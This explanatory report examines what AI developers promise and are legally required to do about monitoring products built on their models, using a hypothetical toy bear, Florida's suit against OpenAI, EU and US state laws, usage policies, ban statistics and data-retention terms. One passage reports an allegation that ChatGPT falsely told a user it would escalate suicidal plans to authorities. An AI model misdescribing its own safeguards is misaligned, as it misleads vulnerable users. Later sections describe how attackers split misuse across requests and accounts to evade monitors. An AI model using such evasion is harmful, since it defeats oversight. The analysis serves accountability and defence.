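The toymaker also has to be careful if it repeats Wexcombe's claim on the bear's box. The FTC advises catalogue sellers to ask manufacturers for proof of their claims and to proceed cautiously if the proof looks questionable. It also tells them that a disclaimer alone usually does not remedy a false claim. By analogy, a toymaker should ask Wexcombe which of the bear's conversations it scans before printing "monitored by Wexcombe".

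A practical weakness of the federal test is that only the FTC can enforce it, so the child's parents cannot sue under the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the method the agency had most often used to recover consumers' money. State consumer laws partly make up for these limits.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act instructs courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and four of the ten counts in Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) rest on the Act. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud. The state's lawyers define deception by quoting a Florida Supreme Court decision whose wording closely follows the FTC's. They seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation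 counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page and its phrase "Built with safety in mind". The state's reply begins "Not so." The state also disputes OpenAI's statements that safety is core to its mission and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", as well as its alleged assurances that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose dangers to children, such as encouragement of self-harm.

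Some of these assurances are easier to challenge than others. A company can defend "built with safety in mind" as puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove or disprove. "Safe by default" is more concrete, because a court can ask what protection a teenager gets when no parent has changed a setting. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not verify users' ages, that parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's, and that even then the alerts cover only "limited situations". If the state proves this, it will have shown that the protections cover less than the general assurance suggests. A claim to monitor can also be checked, so a developer could not easily dismiss it as puffery.

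The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later died by suicide, that it would escalate his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and that it did not do so. OpenAI has said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, so ChatGPT had apparently described a service that the company did not offer. Florida does not list this among the deceptive statements in its consumer-protection counts, but a regulator could reasonably treat a chatbot's account of its own monitoring as a claim by the company. A developer therefore needs to test its model's statements to users about monitoring, as well as edit its website.

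In its negligence count, the state also alleges that the defendants assumed their duties "voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege of selling" ChatGPT. This resembles an undertaking, but the state does not identify a particular promise in that count, or anyone who relied on one. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to be safe and that they decline some harmful requests, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*, which cites Reuters.

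No court has yet decided whether any of the assurances was deceptive. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims raised federal questions, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

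On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. It also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The attorney general argues that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December.

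The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's own app, not its customers' products. Florida's Act would also be of limited use to the burned child, because it excludes personal injury claims. A victory for the state might change what a developer writes, but the child would need another legal basis for compensation.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of a model, here Wexcombe, and the provider of a system built on it, here the toymaker. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give integrators enough information, including the model's usage policy, to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations.

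Integrators are entitled to this documentation whether they buy from Wexcombe or from a cloud host. But the Act does not impose a general duty on most model providers to read or scan what passes through integrators' products, so a toymaker can receive complete documentation for a model whose developer never sees the bear's conversations.

Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act's category of "high-risk" systems depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, while "systemic risk" depends on what the underlying model can do. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model. The provider must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report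 serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 adds monitoring after release to detect large-scale risks, but it doesn't make the developer responsible for moderating every product built on its model.

Wexcombe can't avoid these duties by announcing that it accepts no responsibility for downstream use. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems and left the core duties of model providers in place.

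A public statement can still move some duties to another company. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and an integrator brings the model there anyway inside its own system, the integrator becomes the model's provider. If the maker of an AI system specifies that nobody may convert it into a high-risk system and someone does so anyway, the maker does not have to give the new provider the documentation it would otherwise receive. In both cases the developer has to state a real restriction on use, rather than decline liability for uses it permits.

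### Modified and open-source models

The Commission's guidelines also treat a company that retrains somebody else's model as the provider of the new model if the retraining uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If Wexcombe used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its model, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A toymaker that retrains the model on children's stories with 10<sup>21</sup> operations uses one ten-thousandth of that, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

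When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would exceed the threshold at first.

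The test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from writing documentation for models they have barely changed. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it and stay far below the threshold. The modifier may still have duties as the provider of a system, but for many derivative models the original developer is the only model provider under the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a different test.

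Developers of open-source models need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for integrators if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models whose licence forbids commercial use.

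### Liability for defective products

The AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help them sue over negligence, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive is now the more important European law for the burned child. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

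Under the Directive, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. If a toymaker sells the bear in Germany in 2027, the child could claim against both the toymaker and Wexcombe. Wexcombe would have a defence if the defect lay in the toy's design, for example if the toymaker had put a model meant for adults into the bear without adding a filter.

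A manufacturer used to have a strong defence when a defect appeared only after sale. The revised Directive weakens that defence while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates, or if it authorises somebody else to supply or change a component. During that time, it can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

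Suppose the bear is safe when a parent buys it in March, and Wexcombe changes the model in June so that the bear starts explaining how to light matches. Wexcombe controls the model behind its API, so it can't defend itself by proving that the bear was safe in March. If the toymaker runs downloaded weights instead, Wexcombe could publish a corrected version but could not install it on the toymaker's servers, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as an ability to supply updates. If the toymaker has substantially modified the model outside Wexcombe's control, the toymaker becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Whether a modification is substantial depends on changes in purpose, performance and risk, so a company could make one without coming near the AI Act's one-third threshold.

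The Directive does not require a developer to monitor conversations, but a developer that can update a model and never looks for problems may still be liable for a defect it would have found by looking. It would gain little by stating publicly that it does not monitor.

The developer also cannot contract out of this liability, because Article 15 bars any contract term or national law that limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person. The child can recover from either Wexcombe or the toymaker, whatever indemnity the two companies have agreed. Courts consider how a company presented a product when they decide what safety the public could expect, so a promise of monitoring may raise that expectation. But according to the Directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

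Wexcombe's best argument may be that the bear caused harm by giving information. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper printed a remedy that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised Directive also excludes pure information from its definition of a product. The child's lawyers would answer that the bear differs from a newspaper because its software composed the dangerous reply, and the Directive expressly covers software. No court has settled how *Krone* applies to chatbots. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, but a toymaker that builds such software into a bear is liable for the bear.

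American product law has a similar rule. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid claim for injury to a person. It is harder to say whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed and let the family argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties later settled, so the decision is only an early ruling on what a plaintiff may try to prove.

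A developer also cannot set its standard of care by pointing to what its competitors do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a developer should have scanned for a serious danger it could have detected at little expense, even if no other developer did.

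### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish information about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a count that includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, respond to serious incidents and secure their models' weights. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments.

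SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misstating whether they are following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but injured people cannot sue under these provisions.

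The rule is narrow because "catastrophic" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If Wexcombe falsely claims to scan all API traffic for help with biological weapons, it may violate SB 53, but if it makes the same false claim about dangerous advice to children, the attorney general would have to rely on ordinary consumer law. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to publish which routes it monitors for everyday harms, so a company could comply fully without telling the bear's owner which ones it monitors.

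New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. The RAISE Act has its own rule against misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

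| Part of the duty | What a public statement can change |
|---|---|
| The monitoring that a developer undertakes | It can set the limits, route by route |
| Whether readers are misled | It can prevent this if the limit stands beside the claim |
| Who is the model's provider under the AI Act | It can move the role to an integrator if the developer clearly excludes the EU market |
| The AI Act's documentation and risk duties | Nothing, for a provider that the Act covers |
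| The safety that people may expect of a product in the EU | It can raise or lower expectations, but a warning cannot make a defective product safe |
| An injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive | Nothing |
| Duties to publish under SB 53 and RAISE | Nothing, and a misleading statement can be a separate violation |

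## What usage policies say about enforcement

A regulator or court examining a developer's promise to monitor will find much of the evidence in the developer's usage policy and related pages. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral all publish rules for users and write about enforcement in similar terms, but they commit themselves to very different things.

### Four kinds of sentence

Many sentences that seem to promise protection only set a rule for the user. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who uses the model agrees not to "use, or allow others to use" it for purposes such as exploiting or harming children. A toymaker that puts Llama 4 in a teddy bear has therefore promised Meta to restrain other people as well as itself. A parent may infer that Meta would object to a dangerous bear, but has no reason to think anyone at Meta is monitoring it. Google's *Generative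 AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) consists almost entirely of such rules and contains no sentence about enforcement.

Other sentences reserve a right for the developer, as OpenAI's terms do for apps inside ChatGPT. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Meta's conditions for its Llama API in *Meta right to monitor use for compliance* (2026). Under these conditions, Meta "may" monitor customers' use, "including through automated or manual (human) review". ConductAtlas has found clauses of this type on 263 of 352 platforms. Walmart's clause states what the others imply, that the company has a right to monitor "but not the obligation".

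xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) warns that violations "could result in action against your account" but makes no general claim to monitor. A user can infer that the company may close an account, and nothing about how it would learn of a violation. The company does write that it reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports.

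Some usage policies also describe how the developer enforces them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company's Safeguards Team "implements detection and monitoring to enforce our Usage Policy". OpenAI's policy states that the company monitors and enforces "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes "a combination of automated systems and human review". A reader may infer from these statements that some monitoring takes place, but not how much or on which products.

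Some commitments about enforcement apply only after the company has noticed a possible violation. OpenAI writes that "when we detect" someone trying to plan violence with its tools, "we take action". It could keep this commitment while detecting only one plan in a hundred. Mistral AI promises in its *Usage Policy* (2025) to report all actual or suspected child sexual abuse material and to close the account responsible. This commitment is firm, but it also depends on somebody finding the material.

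The boldest statements claim that safeguards work. Developers mostly make them in announcements and explanatory articles, which lawyers may have edited less heavily. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "protections that are effective in the real world". A parent who reads this will probably think of the toy bear in their child's bedroom, although the sentence is about how Anthropic trains and builds its own model. Meta ties its claim to particular tests, reporting "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" for its model Muse Spark. OpenAI's policy comes close to such a claim when it describes its services as "designed to prevent harm" to young people, but OpenAI does not write there that the design succeeds.

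Anthropic says it monitors for violations, and then that if it suspects one, it "may" warn the user or limit, suspend or end their access. This commits Anthropic to looking for violations but lets it decide how to respond. Readers can easily mistake the two sentences for a promise that violators will lose their accounts.

Small edits to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* have changed the meaning of its statements about enforcement. In an earlier version, the company wrote that its team "will implement" monitoring and described what it might do "if we learn" of a violation. The current version describes monitoring in the present tense, so an outsider can ask whether it is happening now. It also lets Anthropic act on suspicion, which widens the company's right to intervene without giving anyone else a right to demand that it does.

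A model's refusals can add to confusion about how usage policies are enforced. Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern what people do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does and which developers build in through training or filters. If a toy bear that runs on a model declines to discuss matches, a parent may conclude that somebody is supervising it. But a filter can block a reply without human review, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

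### The reach of the rules and the reach of the monitoring

A policy can bind many more people than the developer monitors. Anthropic's covers users of its apps, customers of its API, customers who reach its Claude models through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. A child who talks to a toy bear that runs on Claude is a "user" under the policy, even if the toymaker bought access from a cloud provider. The sentence about monitoring, a few paragraphs later, does not specify which of these access routes are monitored. Anthropic never states that its monitoring covers everyone bound by the policy, though most readers would assume it does.

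Anthropic is more specific about child sexual abuse material. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page with enforcement figures, states that the company uses software to find this material "on our first-party services". That phrase limits the claim, although a parent might not know whether a toy bear connected to Anthropic's API counts as first-party. In its usage policy, Anthropic promises to report such material to the authorities when it detects it, but the policy does not repeat the limit.

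Mistral states most clearly which deployments its usage policy covers. The policy excludes Mistral's open-source models and products hosted on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, so a parent who knows how the bear connects to its model can tell whether the policy applies. But the exclusions remove the rules themselves, leaving other contracts or licences to govern those deployments. A developer could instead apply its ban on endangering children everywhere and state separately that it monitors only its own servers.

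Even Mistral's policy doesn't fully describe enforcement. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) reserves the right to monitor use by automated means on the company's own infrastructure, saying it "may monitor use", and does not mention human review. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* then excludes API traffic from abuse monitoring if the customer has activated zero data retention, under which Mistral does not store prompts and replies. A toymaker would have to read three documents to learn whether Mistral might scan the bear's conversations, and a parent would also need to know which settings the toymaker had chosen.

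OpenAI's description of its monitoring refers to activity on "our services" without distinguishing ChatGPT from the API. Some of the penalties it lists, such as blocking search results, removing forum posts and hiding custom chatbots from its store, fit its own products and would do little about a toy built on its API. But the list also includes ending a customer's access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, so the page plausibly covers the API too. Google's rules apply to "the Google products and services that refer to this policy", so a reader has to check whether each product refers to it.

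ConductAtlas (2026) reports that in October Meta added conditions to its terms for customers who use its models through an authorised cloud platform. The platform may give Meta the customer's organisation name, location, usage volumes and billing details. Meta could perhaps use this information to identify a toymaker, but not to find out that a toy bear had talked about matches.

| Developer | Most definite wording on monitoring | Routes it names for monitoring | What it asks of integrators |
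|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claim about conduct | "Our services", with no further division | Human review of high-stakes actions, protection of minors |
| Anthropic | Claim about conduct | None in the policy, "first-party services" for child-abuse material | Qualified reviewers for high-risk advice, disclosure of AI, extra rules for products serving minors |
| Google | Claim about conduct, on a help page | None | No separate duties |
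| Meta | Reserved right in its API terms, claim about conduct in an announcement | The API, and "live traffic" in the announcement | Disclosure of known dangers to end users |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | None, only a reserved right to act on violations | None | Honesty about the use of AI, compliance with industry regulations |
| Mistral | Reserved right, automated means only | Its own infrastructure | Reports of prohibited content and serious incidents |

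### Work left to the integrator

Developers pass much of the protective work to integrators. Anthropic's requirements are the most detailed of the six. If a product gives someone personal medical or legal advice, a qualified person must review it first and have the authority to change it. The recipient must also be told that AI produced it. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Companies that deploy agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools or browsers, are responsible for what those agents do.

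The disclosure does not have to name Anthropic or Claude. Integrators can therefore keep their suppliers private, but a parent may never learn which developer's policy applies to the bear. That parent can't be misled by a promise they have never seen, but they also can't report the bear to the developer. Developers rely partly on user reports to find violations. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, for example, gives an email address for reporting violations, but only people who know that the product contains Llama would know to use it.

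OpenAI leaves the division of work less clear. Directly after claiming to monitor and enforce, it says it gives developers "practical moderation tools" so that they can support their end users. A toymaker could conclude that it should filter the bear's conversations itself, or that the tools are an optional addition to OpenAI's own checks. OpenAI does not tell the toymaker to use them, but its policy forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, so a careful toymaker would want a filter anyway.

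Mistral requires business customers on its infrastructure to promptly report content that they identify as breaking the usage policy or as dangerous for minors. For models that carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, customers must tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours. They must not report it to a regulator themselves unless the law requires them to. The deadline helps Mistral meet its own reporting duty, but the restriction means a regulator may hear of an incident only if Mistral passes it on.

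Mistral can audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, if the customer runs the model on its own infrastructure. Customers whose contracts cap their usage also report that usage every quarter. An audit could uncover a dangerous product, but the contract's remedies are extra fees and the destruction of unauthorised copies, which suggests that Mistral mainly wants to catch unlicensed use. Mistral should not describe these audits as child-safety monitoring.

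Developers could leave enforcement vague because few laws required more. Klyman noted in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the US government obliged developers to enforce their usage policies. China's 2023 rules did require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, such as by warning users or suspending their service. Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. For hosted models, it was unclear how far private contracts with cloud providers changed the published rules, so readers of a policy might not know which terms bound the host.

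### What the Transparency Index measures

Since 2023, researchers based mainly at Stanford have tried to measure what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves with some help from an AI agent.

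The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and Mistral was in a bottom group of three that averaged 15. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and the effects of that use.

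These totals are a poor guide to how clearly a company describes its monitoring. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, which are of little use to a parent worried about a bear. Mistral scored near the bottom even though its usage policy separates routes more clearly than any of the other five. That version took effect only days before the index came out in December 2025, so the researchers may have scored an older one.

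In Wan and colleagues' comparison of individual companies, OpenAI earned a point that Anthropic missed on only two indicators, one about rewards for people who report flaws and one about how long the company keeps data. Anthropic therefore did at least as well as OpenAI on every indicator for enforcement or monitoring. Data retention is still relevant to enforcement, because reviewers cannot go back to conversations that the company has deleted.

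The index measures disclosure, so a company's score can change while its practice stays the same. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, largely because the researchers had begun asking companies for reports, in which the companies published information they had kept private. Several explained for the first time how they enforced their usage policies. Disclosure alone did not make users safer, but it let outsiders check more of what the companies said.

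The later fall in the average score, from 58 to about 41, is also hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. But the averages alone can't separate such cases from the effect of stricter scoring.

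The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave developers the point for enforcement if they explained how they enforced their usage policy or reported that they did not enforce it. This is a sensible way to score honesty, since admitting to not enforcing a policy gives nobody false assurance. But two developers could earn the same point with opposite practices, so the point was not a sign of protection. The 2025 edition rewrote so many indicators that the 2023 rule is not a reliable guide to its enforcement points.

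The 2023 scores for usage policies as a group have the same limit. OpenAI earned 80% of the available points, Anthropic and Google 60% each, Meta 40% and Amazon 20%. When scoring disclosures about what happens after a model's release, Bommasani and colleagues looked at only one main distribution channel for each company, such as OpenAI's API or, for Meta, Microsoft's Azure cloud. The scores therefore don't cover what a company disclosed about its other channels.

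### What counts of banned accounts can show

Published enforcement figures look like better evidence, because they describe what a company has done. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, so the number of bans had grown almost eightfold.

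The figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but not why the number of bans grew. Anthropic may have got better at detecting abuse, or it may have faced more of it, perhaps from people who register accounts in bulk. It can also ban users for breaking its terms of service or for connecting from a country it does not serve, and the total does not separate these bans from bans for dangerous use.

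Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, which is good evidence that the company makes mistakes and corrects some of them. That rate can't be applied to all bans, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans. A spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may move to another company's chatbot instead.

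To learn from bans how well a developer detects misuse, a reader needs a denominator, which here is the number of accounts that broke the rules, whether or not anyone noticed. Suppose Wexcombe's model has 100 million accounts across all routes, and one in a thousand is used for something dangerous. That makes 100,000 dangerous accounts. If dangerous accounts are spread evenly and Wexcombe bans only those it detects, then

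bans = dangerous accounts × share on monitored routes × share detected there.

Wexcombe reports 10,000 bans. If 100,000 accounts were dangerous, it could have reached that number by monitoring half of all accounts and catching a fifth of the dangerous ones among them, or by monitoring a tenth and catching every dangerous one there. The second approach would leave 90% of accounts unmonitored. In practice, the number of dangerous accounts is also unknown. To estimate it, Wexcombe would have to check a random sample of traffic from every route, including conversations its software had not flagged, but it cannot sample routes on which it receives no text.

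Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse are more informative because they separate detection methods. The company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded file with a list of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers.

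About 84% of the reports came from hash matching, which recognises known files. A talking bear and a child usually exchange words, not files, so hash matching would not detect a conversation that became sexual. The small number of reports about grooming could mean that grooming is rare on Anthropic's services or that it is harder for software to detect. A parent can't tell which from the figures, and the 15,079 reports are not evidence that anyone is checking what the bear says.

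Anthropic also publishes threat reports describing attackers and attack methods it has identified. Such a report can show that the company noticed a particular operation, and sometimes how. But a company can only report the operations it knows about, and it chooses which of those to publish, so the reports don't show how many it missed. OpenAI's total of more than 200 police referrals in one quarter has the same weakness.

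Anthropic publishes reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. It states that these reports cover certain features of Claude.ai, its own chatbot site, so they are not evidence about toys. It does not give a similar breakdown for the 11.4 million bans.

Even a breakdown by route would count an integrator's account the same as any other, however many people use its product. If Wexcombe closes the account of a toymaker that has sold 50,000 bears, it records one ban, as it would for a single spammer. If it fails to notice the toymaker, 50,000 families still have the bear, but Wexcombe has missed only one account.

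## Who reviews traffic on each route to a hosted model

A toymaker that wants to know whether anyone checks its bear's conversations will learn more from developers' and cloud hosts' technical documentation than from a count of banned accounts, which can't show this. The documentation is for customers' engineers and lawyers, who need to know where confidential text goes, so it usually names the company that stores the text and the people who may read it. But it is spread over many documents, and the companies revise it often.

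*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with it. A parent also needs to know who will be told about a problem, because a flag protects the child only if someone receives it and acts on it.

### The developers' own APIs

By default, OpenAI logs API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of its classifiers. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it to, or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party. If a toymaker uses the default settings, OpenAI could therefore read what a toy bear told a child three weeks ago, although staff have little reason to look unless something has drawn their attention to the account.

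Even within one API, logging depends on which function the toymaker's software calls. A talking bear may need one function to transcribe the child's speech, another to write a reply and a third to speak it. OpenAI lists 30 days of abuse-monitoring logs for writing and speaking replies but none for transcription. The child's words are still logged if the software sends the transcript to an OpenAI model to write the reply. If the toymaker uses OpenAI only for transcription and another developer's model for the replies, OpenAI has no abuse-monitoring log of the conversation.

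Customers with confidential data can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not store prompts and replies after processing a request. Its software still checks each request as it arrives. A related option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps text out of the abuse logs but lets customers use features that store data for their own use. Some functions, such as saved conversations and fine-tuning, store data even for ZDR customers.

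ZDR also has exceptions for safety. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, an arrangement it calls Safety Retention. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before withdrawing ZDR. This notice is fair to honest customers, but it also warns anyone misusing the model, and the public never learns that the terms have changed.

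A toymaker might reasonably choose zero data retention (ZDR) to protect children's privacy. But OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. A parent who reads "we never store your child's conversations" on the box should also ask whether the toymaker checks those conversations.

Anthropic's ZDR terms are similar, except that the company says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It says it does not store the customer's text except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Suppose a classifier flags 400 of a toymaker's requests in a week as possible dangers to children. Anthropic could see the flags and question the toymaker or close its account. But if it kept no text, its staff could not read the conversations to find out whether the children were in danger or had asked harmless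 questions.

This form of ZDR covers Anthropic's API and products that use a company's API key, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It does not cover Claude for Work or test versions of products unless the customer has agreed otherwise with Anthropic. It also does not apply to some API features. For example, Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

Without ZDR, Anthropic's retention period depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and their restricted Mythos counterparts, which the company considers capable enough to create elevated risks if misused. Its policy for these models is to keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days and check them with automated systems. It then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep them. For all other Claude models, retention follows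 the customer's existing agreement and settings.

The 30-day rule, the retention rule that Anthropic has publicised most, would probably not apply to a toy bear, because Covered Models are expensive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each exchange with the bear used 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, it would cost 1.5 cents, and a child who had 50 exchanges a day would cost the toymaker over $20 a month. Most toymakers would choose a cheaper model, which the rule would not cover.

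### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Software can catch some dangers in a single exchange. If a child asks how to light a match and the model explains, a scanner can block the reply without storing anything. API requests often include earlier messages too, so a scanner may have a lot of context even under ZDR.

Someone who divides a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces is much harder to spot. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Attackers may also spread their work over several accounts or keep testing a model's safeguards until one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the example of stolen passwords and keys. Each of a thief's requests may look normal, and the company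 may notice the theft only because activity on the account has changed.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a scanner can gain by combining requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers ask a certain type of technical question three times as often as other users. One such question raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.03%, which is far too low to justify a flag. If every further question provides the same amount of independent evidence, then after n questions

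odds of an attacker = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3<sup>n</sup>.

After ten questions, the probability is about 86%. Real questions are rarely independent, so each would give a real system less information. But for a system that deletes all trace of each question after scoring it, the probability never exceeds 0.03%.

A developer that keeps classifier scores but not text, as Anthropic does under zero data retention (ZDR), could still add up the scores. It could not rescan old conversations with a better classifier or search them for attack methods it discovered later. ZDR therefore weakens detection most for slow, scattered misuse and much less for openly dangerous requests.

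Retaining text would not be enough to protect a child who tells the bear about a frightening adult in several separate conversations. Every family's conversations reach the developer through the toymaker's one account, so the developer would also need the toymaker's software to label which requests came from the same bear.

### How the retention rules changed in 2026

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction and immediately discarding the data. Anthropic says its business customers generally accepted this argument, but many could not easily use a model on those terms, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

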